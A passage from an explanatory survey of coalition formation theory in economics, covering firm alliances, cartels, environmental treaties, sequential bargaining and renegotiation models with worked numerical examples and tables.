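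The same calculation gives the size of the larger alliance for any number of firms, n. If k firms form one alliance and the remaining n − k form another, the index for the larger alliance is (n + 1)k − k² − (n − k)². This is largest at k = (3n + 1)/4, which is Bloch's result. The formula gives 4 for five firms and 7 for nine firms. In the nine-firm case, the two firms left out form their own alliance. When the formula doesn't give a whole number, the nearest whole number is best.

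Consumers would be better off if all the firms joined one alliance, because every firm's costs would be at their lowest and output at its highest. In a four-firm example, Yi calculates that exclusion leaves total surplus, meaning profits plus the benefit to buyers, 21.5 percent below its maximum. In an antitrust case, Dean Witter, which issued the Discover card, alleged that the Visa joint venture had harmed it by denying it membership. Visa replied that its rules protected its past investments. In 1993, the US Federal Communications Commission strongly urged three rival groups developing high-definition television to merge, and they formed the "Grand Alliance".

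In the five-firm example with A = 17, the excluded firm could pay to get in, because admitting it would cost the four members 10.2 in total and would be worth 12.4 to the newcomer. But with nine firms and A between 55 and 128, the firms earn more in total when one stays outside an alliance of eight than when all nine join, so no entry fee could satisfy both sides. According to Yi, this happens because a single alliance lowers the price as well as the costs. If the excluded firm was producing very little, the savings on its output don't make up for the lower price that every firm receives.

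Yi (1996), in *Endogenous formation of customs unions under imperfect competition*, finds a similar pattern for customs unions, which also harm outsiders. If unions must admit any country that applies, the result is global free trade.

A veto over new members has opposite effects depending on the direction of the spillover. When spillovers are positive, the veto helps hold a group together, because a member that leaves can't count on the group carrying on without it. When they are negative, members use it to keep out firms or countries that want to join.

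### Exceptions

The size of a stable group depends on more than the sign of the spillover. *Stable Coalitions* compares different orders of moves, membership rules and payoffs, and finds stable sizes ranging from a few signatories to everyone.

When joining an alliance requires the members' consent, the alliances that form depend heavily on how much each additional partner saves the others. In Bloch's model, costs fall by the same amount with each new partner. If each new partner saves more than the one before, existing members have more to gain by admitting others. In one of Yi's examples, the savings grow exponentially with the size of the alliance, and the members admit everyone. If each new partner saves less than the one before, the industry can split into more than two alliances. In another example, unit cost is 1 divided by the size of the alliance. With three to seven firms in the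 industry, one is left out, and with eight to 36, three alliances of different sizes form.

Members also have less reason to exclude a firm when the firms sell different products, because a rival's lower costs then hurt them less. Let β measure how closely the products compete, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. In Bloch's linear model, the members admit everyone if β is at most 2/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for five firms.

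Open membership leads to a single alliance only if the firms are alike. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) lets some firms benefit more than others from having partners. Suppose four firms' unit costs fall by 1, 3, 5 and 6 respectively for each member of their alliance. The first firm stays out, even though the other three can't refuse it, because joining would cut its own unit cost by 3 but its rivals' by 3, 5 and 6. If the unit costs instead fall by 1, 2, 5 and 6, no arrangement is stable, because some firm always gains by moving.

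For positive spillovers, the clearest exception is a weakest-link public good, where everyone's benefit depends on the smallest contribution. A player can't free-ride by contributing less than the others, since that would lower its own benefit too. Dykes work this way, because the water comes in at the lowest point. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, also mention measures against money laundering and the protection of species that live in several countries.

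Suppose that the regions' benefit depended on the smallest clean-up instead of the total, so that each earned the smallest z minus the cost of its own clean-up, z²/2. Each region, and any group of regions acting together, would want everyone to do one unit. Regions might get stuck at a lower level, each unwilling to do more than the others, but Caparrós and Finus assume that they settle on the level best for all. Identical regions then gain nothing from a treaty, and every coalition is stable because none changes how much any region cleans up.

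When players differ, a treaty could raise the smallest contribution, but any group that does so is unstable unless its members can pay each other. Suppose regions A and B gain 1 and 3 from each unit of the smaller of their two clean-ups. Acting alone, both do one unit, because A won't do more, and they earn 0.5 and 2.5. The best joint plan is two units each, but A would leave because it would earn 0 while B earned 4. Caparrós and Finus prove that, with payments, there is always at least one stable group that raises the smallest contribution and leaves everyone better off. If B pays A 1 under the joint plan, they earn 1 and 3, and neither wants to leave.

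## Why identical players end up in unequal groups

In most of the membership games in the last section, players choose their groups simultaneously. In many negotiations, however, someone moves first, and an early departure changes the choices left to everyone else. In Bloch's 1996 model, which Yi used for the alliance that shuts out one firm in five, groups form one after another. Ray and Vohra (1999) study a similar game with fewer restrictions on how members share their payoff. Even when the players in this game are identical, they often end up in groups of different sizes, with very different payoffs.

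### One group at a time

The bargaining goes like this:

1. One player makes the first proposal, which names a group that includes the proposer and offers a division of the group's payoff.
2. The invited players answer in turn. If they all accept, the group forms and leaves the negotiation, and one of the remaining players makes the next proposal.
3. If somebody refuses, that player makes the next proposal after a delay.
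4. The game ends when every player is in a group or has chosen to be alone.

Once a group forms, it can't gain or lose members or dissolve. Everyone knows from the start who proposes first and in what order the others answer.

A group's payoff can depend on which groups form later, so a proposer must specify how members will divide the payoff under every coalition structure that could still form. Bloch avoids this by assuming that members share according to a fixed rule, such as equal division. Ray and Vohra allow any division and assume that refusing a proposal causes a delay, which makes later payoffs worth less.

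Suppose that identical players expect a group of t members to be worth v, and let x be what a player gets by proposing that group. Anyone who refuses can make the same proposal one period later, which is worth δx today. The proposer therefore has to offer δx to each of the t − 1 others, and keeps x = v − (t − 1)δx. Solving for x gives

x = v/(1 + (t − 1)δ).

If two regions form a group worth 4 and δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 2.11 and its partner 1.89. As δ approaches 1, the shares approach equality. Bargaining therefore leads identical, patient players to the equal division that Bloch assumes. So a proposer looks for the group with the highest payoff per member, even if a larger group would have a higher total.

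Ray and Vohra also assume that players ignore earlier offers and refusals. A proposal depends only on which groups have already formed and who remains, and a reply depends only on those facts and the current offer. Without this assumption, a game with three or more players has a huge number of equilibria, even if there are no spillovers. Ray and Vohra concede that there is "no logically convincing way to rule out such equilibria", and defend their restriction as a natural way to play.

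### Two to five regions

The clean-air example is easiest to solve by working backward. Once some regions have formed a group and left, their clean-up adds the same amount to every remaining region's payoff, whatever the remaining regions do. So after one of four regions leaves, the other three face the same choice as three regions with no neighbours.

The table gives the payoff to each member of the first group to form, if the rest then group themselves in their own interest.

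| Number of regions | First group has 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.5 | **2** | | | |
| Three | 4.5 | 3 | **4.5** | | |
| Four | **9.5** | 6 | 5.5 | 8 | |
| Five | 10.5 | 11 | 8.5 | 9 | **12.5** |

When there are only two regions, they join up because each earns 2 together and 1.5 apart. With three, a region that stays alone knows that the other two will join up, so it earns 4.5, the same as if all three cooperate. Under equal division, Ray and Vohra (2001) break this tie by assuming that an indifferent proposer picks the larger group. When proposers can offer any division, the tie disappears because delay reduces payoffs. The region that proposes the group of three keeps 13.5/(1 + 2δ), which is more than 4.5 for any discount factor δ below 1.

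With four regions, the first to move stays alone. It knows that the other three will then cooperate, which gives it 9.5 and each of them 5.5. Full cooperation would give it only 8.

All five regions cooperate because the other four would not stay together if one left. They would split into one and three, as four regions always do, and the region that left would earn 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gets when all five cooperate. Two regions that left together would do slightly better, because the other three would stay together, but each of the two would still earn only 11.

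### A rule for any number of players

Ray and Vohra's 1999 paper turns this reasoning into an algorithm for any game with identical players. The algorithm starts with one remaining player and works up to larger numbers. For each collection of groups that might already have left, it finds the next group size that gives each member the highest payoff, using the answers already found for the players who would then remain. If two sizes tie, it picks the larger.

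For the regions, the 2001 paper reduces the algorithm to a list of the numbers at which everyone cooperates, starting with 1. To test a number n, the algorithm subtracts the largest listed number below n, then the largest listed number that fits into the remainder, and so on until nothing remains. The subtracted numbers are the sizes of the groups that could form instead of full cooperation. If all n regions cooperate, each earns n²/2. If this is at least what a member of the smallest group would earn, n goes on the list and all the regions cooperate. Otherwise, the prediction is that the regions split into these groups, with the smallest leaving first and the largest forming last.

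The list begins 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 31, 48, 74. It matches the Fibonacci numbers up to 13, but the next number is 20 rather than 21. The list never ends, so for any number of regions, some larger number would cooperate fully.

| Number of regions | Groups, in order of leaving | Each member of the first group earns | Each member of the last group earns | Each would earn if all cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
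| 6 | 1, 5 | 25.5 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 7 | 2, 5 | 27 | 16.5 | 24.5 |
| 12 | 1, 3, 8 | 73.5 | 42 | 72 |

The first region to move sometimes does better by leaving with a partner, as it does when there are seven regions. If it left alone, the other six would split into groups of one and five, and it would earn 26.5. If it left in a pair, the other five would stay together, and it would earn 27. An early group tries to choose its size so that the remaining regions will form large groups. With eight regions, the best size for a departing group is three, which earns each member 29.5. Each would earn 32 from full cooperation, so all eight cooperate.

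With twelve regions, 8 is the largest listed number below 12, and 3 is the largest that fits into the remaining 4. There are 77 ways to divide twelve regions into groups if only the sizes matter, but applying the rule requires comparing only one of them with full cooperation.

The algorithm's prediction depends on players making offers that others will accept. Ray and Vohra show that an equilibrium without stalling exists if the members of a later group never earn more each than the members of an earlier one. When that condition fails, players may prefer to wait. In one of their five-player examples, the algorithm predicts a group of four, whose members earn 1.5 each, and a single player who earns 2. In another equilibrium of the same example, two players keep making offers that they know the others will refuse. The other three eventually settle for a group in which they earn about 1 each,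 and the two who waited then form a pair and earn about 4 each. This can't happen with the firms or the regions, because both examples satisfy a stronger condition, which guarantees that the algorithm's answer is the only one if players are patient enough.

### How unequal and how wasteful

Suppose that the players are identical and earn the most in total when they all cooperate. If they divide into groups of equal size, they all earn the same, but less than an equal share of the grand coalition's payoff. The first proposer could then make every player better off by inviting everyone and offering equal shares. So if the players end up earning less than the maximum total, their payoffs must be unequal. For example, if four regions split into two pairs, each region would earn 6, and any of them could instead propose full cooperation, which would give each region 8.

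For the regions, Ray and Vohra prove the stronger result that no two groups have the same size. Two groups of m regions produce 2m² units of clean air between them, so ignoring everyone else, each region earns 2m² − m²/2 = 1.5m². If the groups merged, each region would earn (2m)²/2 = 2m². The first region to propose one of these groups would have earned more by inviting the members of both.

The largest group therefore has more than half of the regions. The next largest has more than half of the remaining regions, and so on, so the number of groups grows very slowly with the number of regions. With n regions, there are fewer than log₂n + 1 groups, which allows at most seven groups for 100 regions and ten for 1,000. The waste is also limited. In this example, each member of a group with more than half of the regions earns at least a quarter of what full cooperation would give, and members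 of smaller groups earn more than that. Ray and Vohra raise the guaranteed share of the maximum total from a quarter to a third.

The result can be much better than the guarantee. A hundred regions would form groups of 1, 5, 20 and 74 and get about 77 percent of the maximum total. In the single-treaty game, where no group larger than three lasts, a hundred regions got about 0.1 percent of the possible gain.

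The difference comes from what a region expects to happen if it stays out. A signatory of the single treaty expects the others to keep the treaty without it. In the sequential game, a region in the group of 74 earns 3,164. It would earn 5,901.5 as the lone region, but another region has already taken that place. If one of the 74 also chose to be alone, the remaining 73 would divide into groups of 5, 20 and 48. The region that chose to be alone would then earn 3,155.5, slightly less than in the group of 74, so it joins.

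### Who gets to free-ride

The four regions have the same costs, benefits and bargaining skill. One earns 9.5 while the others earn 5.5 only because it had the first chance to stay alone. The theory can therefore predict the sizes of the groups, but it can predict who will be in them only from the order of moves.

The other three can't pay the free-rider to cooperate before it leaves, because any of the four could be the free-rider and there isn't enough to pay them all. If each region has an equal chance of moving first, its average payoff is 26/4 = 6.5, compared with 8 under full cooperation. All four would gain by promising, before they knew the order, not to leave. But they would have to negotiate this promise too, and whoever spoke first could refuse to make it.

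When players differ, the order of moves can also change which groups form. In another example from the 1999 paper, players 1 and 2 are worth 3 as a pair, all three players are worth 4 together, and every other group is worth nothing. If player 1 or 2 moves first, the two of them pair up, take about 1.5 each and leave player 3 with nothing. If player 3 moves first, it offers the other two about 1.5 each to join a group of three and keeps about 1, so the total is 4 instead of 3.

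### The cartel

For firms choosing output, the result turns on how many of them have to merge before merging pays. Suppose that s of n separate firms merge. Apart, they earn 144s/(n + 1)² in total. Merged, they compete with n − s outsiders and earn 144/(n − s + 2)². Let a = n − s + 1, one more than the number of outsiders. The merger doesn't lose money if

(s + a)² ≥ s(a + 1)²,

which simplifies to (s − 1)(s − a²) ≥ 0. So the merging firms must number at least a². They need at least four firms if there is one outsider, nine if there are two and 16 if there are three. Setting s equal to (n − s + 1)² and solving for s gives the threshold

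s = (2n + 3 − √(4n + 5))/2,

rounded up to a whole number. As a share of the industry, the threshold is lowest when there are five firms, of which exactly four need to merge to break even. This is the source of the 80 percent figure that Salant, Switzer and Reynolds found.

The threshold also gives the equilibrium of the sequential game. Firms choose one after another to stay alone until the number remaining is the smallest that can merge without reducing their profits, and those firms then form a cartel. With ten firms, the formula gives about 8.1, so the cartel needs nine. The first firm stays out and earns 16, while the other nine share 16 and earn about 1.78 each. The second firm joins the cartel because, if it also stayed out, the remaining eight would be too few to merge profitably, and all ten firms would stay separate and earn 144/121, or about 1.19, each.

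| Number of firms | Firms that stay out |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | 1 |
| 11 to 18 | 2 |
| 19 to 28 | 3 |

Ray and Vohra prove that this is the only equilibrium when players are patient enough. Bloch, who first solved the cartel example with equal shares, found two equilibrium structures in some cases. Unlike the regions, the firms never return to full cooperation as their number grows. Ray points out that consumers would prefer less cooperation, so the outcome is inefficient only from the firms' point of view.

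The result for five firms differs from that of Ray and Vohra's method of equilibrium binding agreements, in which the four firms left behind split into two pairs. Those pairs lasted because breaking up one would also have broken up the other. In the sequential game, a pair that has formed can't break up. If two of the four formed a pair, the other two would separate to earn 5.76 each instead of 4.5, and each member of the pair would get only 2.88. So the four merge and earn 4 each, while the outsider earns 16. The nine-firm cartel, which was stable under the earlier method, also loses a member in the sequential game.

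### If chance picks the next proposer

A player who refuses an offer in these models always gets to make the next one, which is a strong bargaining position. In *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, Montero (2021) instead picks the next proposer at random after each refusal. Refusing is then riskier because another player may form a group without the refuser.

This changes the answer for the four regions. Suppose each is equally likely to be picked to propose, and all are very patient. If they always expected full cooperation, refusing an offer would be worth 8, and a proposer would do better to stay alone and earn 9.5. But if they always expected the proposer to stay alone, refusing would be worth only 6.5, the average of one payoff of 9.5 and three of 5.5. A proposer could then invite the other three regions, offer them 6.5 each and keep 12.5.

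Neither expectation can be right all the time, so the proposer must randomize. In the equilibrium that treats the regions alike, it invites everyone with probability 2/3 and stays alone with probability 1/3. Refusing is then worth (2/3) × 8 + (1/3) × 6.5 = 7.5. If the proposer invites everyone, it keeps 32 − 3 × 7.5 = 9.5, the same as it gets by staying alone. The prediction that four regions never cooperate fully therefore depends on the assumption that a region that refuses proposes next. Payoffs are unequal even in the grand coalition, where the proposer earns 9.5 and the other three regions earn 7.5 each, however patient they are.

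In that equilibrium, the regions at least have the same prospects before chance picks the proposer. Montero shows that identical players with equal chances of proposing can have different prospects from the start. In a five-player example, a group of three is worth 9 and the remaining pair is worth 8, so a member of the pair does better. In one equilibrium, everybody invites players 1 and 2 into the group of three. These two expect about 2.5, because they always end up in the group that is worth less per member, and the other three expect about 4. Because players 1 and 2 expect so little, they accept the smallest shares, which is why everyone keeps inviting them. This can happen only because of spillovers, or at least because of what remains for the players outside the first group, since a player whom nobody invites would usually be worse off.

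A game can also have several equilibria that treat everyone alike. Montero gives a five-player example without spillovers, in which a pair is worth 4, a group of three 9, a group of four 11.5 and all five 13. If the players expect a group of three followed by a pair, each expects 2.6. Adding a fourth member would raise the group's worth by 2.5, but that member would have to receive about 2.6, so nobody does it. If they expect a group of four, each expects 2.3. The fourth member then adds 2.5 and receives only 2.3, so the group stays at four. So the algorithm's single answer doesn't carry over to this version of the game.

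Neither way of choosing proposers always gives the players a higher total. Suppose there are five players, and a group of three is worth 14, a group of four or five is worth 18, and smaller groups are worth nothing. If the player who refuses an offer proposes next, partners demand nearly equal shares, and a group of three forms because 14/3 is more than 18/4. If the proposer is chosen at random, each player expects only 3.6 and accepts about that much, so the proposer forms a group of four and keeps about 7.2. The total is higher, but the shares are more unequal. In other examples, the total is higher when the refuser proposes next.

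### When the payoffs are unique

When a game has several equilibria, its predictions are hard to use, because a change in the game might just move the players from one equilibrium to another. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2026) studies when bargaining with random proposers has only one possible set of expected payoffs. The setting is narrower than in the models above. There are no spillovers, the game ends as soon as one coalition forms, and everyone outside it gets nothing.

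Even there, the payoffs may not be unique. In one three-player example, the value to player 1 of waiting for the next round can be about 2.2, 2 or 1.5, although adding a member always raises a coalition's worth and no proposer wants to pass. Players 2 and 3 can each take what they are worth alone or propose the grand coalition. If they propose the grand coalition more often, player 1's value of waiting falls by more than either of theirs rises. Each of them can then form the grand coalition by offering the other two players less in total, which gives them more reason to propose it.

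Evdokimov proves that expected payoffs are unique if every proposer strictly prefers forming a coalition to passing and the coalitions' worths satisfy an exchange condition. Under this condition, any player who is in one allowed coalition but not in another can move to the other, perhaps in exchange for one of its members, leaving two allowed coalitions whose combined worth is no lower than before. With three players, the condition always holds if the allowed coalitions are exactly those with two or three members. It fails in the example above, where players can also act alone.

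The theorem assumes that payoffs don't depend on what outsiders do and that only one group can form, so it doesn't cover the firms or the regions. The one-group restriction matters by itself, as Montero's example shows, where a group of three earns 9 and a group of four earns 11.5. If the game ended after the first group formed, players who expected a group of three would each expect only 9/5 = 1.8. A fourth member would then add 2.5 and need to be given only about 1.8, so the group of three would not last. It lasts in Montero's game because the two players left over can still earn 4.

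### Leaving for good

The most serious objection to all these results is that they assume a player who leaves can't come back. Once one of the four regions has committed to staying alone, the others have a reason to reopen the talks. Full cooperation is worth 32, and the three would earn 16.5 between them without the fourth. If they paid the fourth anything between 9.5 and 15.5 to join, all four would gain. Ray and Vohra give the example of 14, which leaves the other three with 6 each instead of 5.5.

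They reply that this deal can only come after the region has left. Before that, any proposal to cooperate fully gives some region 8 or less, and that region can get at least 9.5 by committing to stay alone. The region can demand 14 only because it has left, so the regions have to go through the wasteful stage first.

How long that stage lasts depends on how hard it is to undo a commitment. A region that has built dirty factories may have to tear them down to clean up more, and if this costs too much, the groups of one and three are the final outcome. If it can fit filters to the existing factories at moderate cost, the regions may eventually reach full cooperation, but the delay and the refitting will leave them worse off than if they had cooperated from the start. Ray and Vohra also consider a commitment that costs nothing to reverse, such as a region's declaration before an international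 court that it will sign nothing that gives it less than it would earn alone. Full cooperation could then follow with no loss, but on unequal terms, because the region that made the declaration would still be paid for it.

Their model leaves out this second round of talks, so it can't predict whether the regions would always reopen their agreements or how they would divide the gain.

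## How coalitions change over time when agreements can be reopened

The sequential bargaining game stops when the last group forms, although the four regions could still gain if the other three paid the lone region to join them. To predict what they would do next, a model has to let players regroup repeatedly and earn payoffs in the meantime. *Coalition formation as a dynamic process* (Konishi and Ray, 2003) provides a framework for this that several later papers use.

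### Beliefs that come true

In each period, the players are in some state x, which describes the current groups and gives player i a payoff of uᵢ(x) for that period. The rules specify which coalitions can move everyone from x to which other states. In a repeated game, by contrast, past moves don't change what the players can do next. Agreements bind for one period, and then the players can write new ones.

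All players hold the same beliefs about the future. They think that state y will follow state x with probability p(x, y), where y can be x itself. Player i's long-run value of being in state x is then

vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) + δ Σ p(x, y) vᵢ(y),

where the sum runs over every possible next state y. The value is what the player earns now plus the discounted average value of wherever the process goes next.

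The beliefs are an equilibrium if the players' own choices confirm them. This takes two conditions:

- The process moves from x to y only if some coalition can make that move, none of its members has a lower value at y than at x, and the coalition has no other move that all its members like better.
- If some coalition has a move that raises the value of all its members, the process leaves x.

Konishi and Ray prove that such beliefs exist whenever the number of states is finite. Players look only at the immediate result of a move when δ is 0, and care mostly about where the process ends up when δ is close to 1.

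Reopening can destabilize the three-firm cartel. If the firms always share equally and any firm can walk out, the cartel can't be an absorbing state, meaning one the process never leaves. Suppose it were. A firm that walked out would earn 16 for one period. Its former partners would then split up, since they earn more apart than as a pair, and all three firms would return to the cartel a period later. The firm that left would earn 16, 9, 12, 12 and so on instead of 12 in every period. It would gain 4 and then lose 3 a period later, so leaving is profitable at every δ. If the firms are patient, one equilibrium is a permanent cycle from cartel to break-up to competition and back, with a random firm leaving each time. Each firm then averages about 10.6 a period.

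The threat of permanent competition holds the cartel together under the grim trigger, or in models where a departure is final. Here that threat isn't credible, because three separate firms always gain by reuniting. Konishi and Ray find a similar limit in the prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two players earn 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does, and a lone defector earns t. If the process is deterministic, cooperation can be an absorbing state only if t is at most 1 + δ, because the defector loses just one period of cooperation before the players return to it.

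### Why one starting point can lead to different paths

The order in which coalitions get to move can affect what players earn. In one of Konishi and Ray's examples, three players earn 2 each as a group. Players 1 and 2 could earn 3 each as a pair, and players 2 and 3 could form a pair that gives player 2 a payoff of 4 and player 3 a payoff of 1. Every other group earns nothing. If the discount factor δ is above 1/2, player 2 leaves the group of three alone, earns nothing for one period, and then pairs up with player 3 for good. Player 1 foresees this and would rather leave with player 2 first, to earn 3 for one period before player 2 joins player 3. It can do so only if the pair gets to move before player 2 moves alone. Both paths lead to the same absorbing state, but player 1 earns more if it leaves with player 2.

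Random choices can keep the players moving forever. Suppose that any two of three players can share a room, and the one left out earns nothing. In each pair, one partner earns 1 and the other earns r, which is less than 1. The partner who earns r can always earn 1 by leaving with the player who has no room. No pair can last forever, since a player who knew it would end up in a lasting pair would abandon any other arrangement to get there, and this sets the rotation going again. If r is at most 1/(1 + δ), the pairs change every period. If r is higher, the partner who earns r hesitates, because a player who switches now is the next to be left out. The only equilibrium then has the pair break up in each period with probability

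(1 − r)(1 − δ)/(δ(2r − 1)).

With r = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, this is 1/27, so a pair lasts 27 periods on average. The cycle is slower when players are more patient, but it still continues.

The same game can also have several sets of beliefs that come true. In another example, two players can move in a cycle from state A to B, C, D and back to A.

| State | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Who can move to the next state |
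|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | Both together |
| B | 6 | 1 | Player 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | Both together |
| D | 1 | 6 | Player 1 |

Suppose the players expect to stay at A or C once they reach it. At A, player 1 could earn 6 by agreeing to move to B, but player 2 would then move on to C, where player 1 would earn nothing forever. If δ is above 2/3, player 1 refuses, and A is an absorbing state with payoffs of 2 and 0. If the players instead expect to keep cycling, each averages 2.25, so both do better than at A, and both are willing to continue. To escape the worse equilibrium, they would have to change their plans at A and C together, but the equilibrium conditions test only one move at a time.

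Beliefs can also undo a good outcome. Suppose that two players earn 1 each if both stick to a joint plan and 0 each if both drop it. If only one drops it, that player earns −1 and the other −5. If each expects one of them, at random, to drop the plan next period, then sticking to it now is worth 1 − 3δ. Dropping it now is worth −1, which is at least as good if δ is 2/3 or more. The plan then collapses for good, although it would have lasted forever if both players had expected it to.

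Requiring shared beliefs rules out some outcomes. Michael Chwe's largest consistent set, from 1994, contains states that survive because any coalition that moved might end up with a result one of its members regrets. Konishi and Ray give an example in which three players earn 2 each, and either player 3 or the pair of 1 and 2 can end this state. Then either player 2 acts and chooses payoffs of 6, 6 and 0, or players 1 and 3 act and choose 1, 0 and 6. The state is in Chwe's set because the pair fears the second result and player 3 fears the first. But if everyone agrees on the probability that player 2 acts next, at least one side expects to gain by moving, so patient players always leave this state.

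Finally, models differ in whether the next move can depend on past moves. In Konishi and Ray's model, it depends only on the current state. Vartiainen (2011), in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium*, lets it also depend on how the players reached that state, and proves that there is then always an equilibrium without randomness that ends in an absorbing state.

In the roommate example, suppose that players 1 and 2 share a room and the plan is for them to stay together. Under the plan, if player 2 leaves to join player 3, player 3 then leaves player 2 for player 1, and this new pair stays together. With r = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, player 2 would give up 0.8 in every period for a single payoff of 1, so it doesn't leave. Players 1 and 3 both gain by carrying out the threat. The same kind of plan can protect any of the three pairs, so the cycling stops, but the theory no longer predicts which pair will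 last.

Vartiainen also shows that the absorbing states lie in Chwe's largest consistent set, and gives a procedure that finds such an equilibrium in finite time. Dutta and Vartiainen's *Coalition Formation and History Dependence* (2020) also lets expectations depend on past moves and requires coalitions to choose their best available move. Under these assumptions, stable outcomes exist in every finite game and in partition function games with transferable payoffs, which include games with spillovers.

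### When the players reach the highest total

The ability to renegotiate does not guarantee the highest total payoff, even though players who have settled for less can always try again, as in Coase's argument. The result depends on whose consent a change requires and on whether the change can hurt anyone else.

Gomes and Jehiel (2004), in *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, study players who can pay each other to change the state. In each period, a randomly chosen player proposes a move and payments to the players whose consent it needs, and the move happens if they all accept. A proposer can commit only to the current move. If players are patient, the starting state doesn't affect the long-run outcome. All the players together can always move to any state and compensate one another, so two outcomes with different total payoffs can't both last.

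The long-run outcome can be wasteful. In one example, three legislators choose among four policies, and any two legislators can change the policy.

| Policy | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| D | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Everyone likes D best. If δ is below 0.46, the legislators adopt D and keep it. Suppose instead that they are patient and expect to return to D after any departure. Legislators 1 and 2 together earn 3.2 under D. If they switch to A, they earn only 2.5 for a while, but legislator 3 now earns nothing and will pay to go back. There is a two-thirds chance that legislator 1 or 2 makes the next proposal and takes the whole gain of 2.3 from returning to D. Their expected joint payoff is then about 2.5 + (2/3) × 2.3 = 4.03, so they leave D. With δ = 0.9, the equilibrium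 cycles through A, B and C forever and never returns to D, because after any return two legislators could leave again to make the third pay.

The legislators can leave D without the consent of the one they hurt. Gomes and Jehiel prove that patient players are sure to reach an efficient state, whoever gets to propose, exactly when there is some efficient state that no group can leave, even in several steps, in a way that makes someone worse off without their consent. If leaving D required unanimity, the legislators would settle there.

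In their model, everyone whose group changes must consent. Breaking up a grand coalition therefore takes unanimity, and patient players always form one eventually if it has the highest total payoff. Under these rules, both the three firms and the four regions would end up cooperating fully, whatever groups they started in. But if a region could leave alone while the other three stayed together, the payoff to each of the three would fall from 8 to 5.5, and full cooperation would no longer be guaranteed. If smaller groups have the highest total payoff, the players may never settle. In one example, three players earn 1 each when separate, while any pair earns 2 each and leaves the third with −2. If a grand coalition is too costly to form, the players keep forming and breaking up pairs, although staying separate has the highest total.

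Kyle Hyndman and Debraj Ray's *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements* (2007) studies agreements that can be changed only if every signatory consents. Under this rule and without spillovers, every equilibrium leads to an efficient absorbing state, whether or not players' moves depend on the past. No outsider can reduce members' payoffs from a signed agreement, so a patient player gives up an agreement only for something at least as good. In the roommate game, the partner who gets 1 could refuse to release the other, and the rotation would stop.

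With spillovers, efficiency can depend on the number of players. Hyndman and Ray show that outcomes are efficient with three players, because each has enough power to veto changes. With four players, two separate pairs can each reorganise without the other's consent, even if this hurts the other pair. Hyndman and Ray give a four-player game in which, if moves depend only on the current state, every equilibrium is inefficient from every starting point. So permanent contracts don't guarantee the highest total payoff, even when players are free to renegotiate them.

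### Agreements built on earlier agreements

Suppose three regions have an agreement and a fourth wants to join. How much the fourth can demand depends on which agreements the others have already signed. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) therefore defines a state as the list of all agreements in force, including smaller ones inside larger ones. When players sign a new agreement, they divide the gain over the state without it, and each gets a positive share. With equal shares, a global agreement would give the four regions the following payoffs.

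| Agreements already in force | Payoffs before | Payoffs under a global agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 each | 8 each |
| One pair | 4, 4, 5.5, 5.5 | 7.25, 7.25, 8.75, 8.75 |
| Two pairs | 6 each | 8 each |
| A group of three | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 9.5 | 7, 7, 7, 11 |

A region that stays out while the others sign can earn 11 by joining last. The first mover in the sequential game could hope to do the same after reopening the talks.

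Everyone covered by a new agreement must sign it. Ending an agreement also ends every larger agreement that contains it, because one of the larger agreement's signatories no longer exists. Heitzig considers one rule that requires everyone in the outermost agreement to consent to the ending, and another that lets any member of an agreement end it. The second rule is closer to real treaties, which usually let any party withdraw.

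Heitzig restricts which moves can happen, without specifying who makes proposals. Everyone whose consent a move needs must value it at least as much as continuing the negotiation, and no subset of those players may have another move available that they all prefer. Staying put counts as a move that any player can call for. If some player likes an allowed move best, that move must happen with positive probability. Heitzig also constructs a bargaining game, with proposals, amendments and a final unanimous vote, whose equilibria satisfy these conditions as the delay after a failed vote becomes negligible.

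### Why a global agreement lasts

If ending a grand coalition requires everyone's consent, players who reach one never leave it, whatever their discount factor. They would all agree to leave only if each expected a higher payoff, but the grand coalition already has the highest total payoff, so they can't all gain.

If one member can end an agreement, the argument depends on the order of signing. Ending the global agreement returns the regions to the state just before they signed it, so a region that gains by ending it would not have signed. A region that gains by ending a smaller agreement inside the global one, such as the group of three, could have done so one step earlier with the same result, and would have preferred that to signing. Either way, the regions would never have reached the global agreement.

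This proof relies on Heitzig's assumption that a member can't withdraw while the others keep the agreement. If all four regions signed a global agreement directly and one ended it, they would all be separate and earn 3.5 each, much as under the gamma forecast. If the other three could stay together instead, the region that left would earn 9.5 and might then rejoin for 11, compared with 8 if it had never left. We can therefore infer little from the result about a treaty that survives the loss of a member.

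The players also can't settle permanently in anything smaller than the grand coalition, because they can always sign an agreement that covers everyone and gives each of them a share of the gain. The proof requires that players can make payments of any size and, if one member alone can end an agreement, that certain exact ties don't occur. With a cap on payments, some players might lose from full cooperation, and a smaller grouping could last. Without a cap, the process either ends in a grand coalition or keeps moving among smaller groupings forever.

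### When the players get there

Heitzig proves that the players reach a grand coalition in three cases.

If players are impatient enough, they never end an agreement that benefits them now, so they only add new ones, and n players reach the grand coalition in at most n − 1 moves. The threshold for the discount factor δ can be very low. For the four regions, a region's payoff differs by at most 7.5 between states, and the smallest gain from signing any agreement is 0.5. Heitzig's formula then guarantees full cooperation if δ is below 0.5/(2 × 7.5 + 0.5) = 1/31.

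This result also requires that every agreement benefit its signatories as a group, which isn't always true. Consider three players who each choose a contribution q to a public good. Each earns Q − Q²/2 − q²/2, where Q is the total, so extra contributions are worth less as the total rises. Acting separately, each contributes 1/4 and earns 7/16. If two of them form a pair, they raise their contributions to 1/3 each, and the third cuts its contribution to 1/6. The pair's joint payoff falls from 7/8 to 31/36, a loss of 1/72, while the outsider's rises from 7/16 to 17/36. The pair loses because the outsider reacts, as in the merger of two firms.

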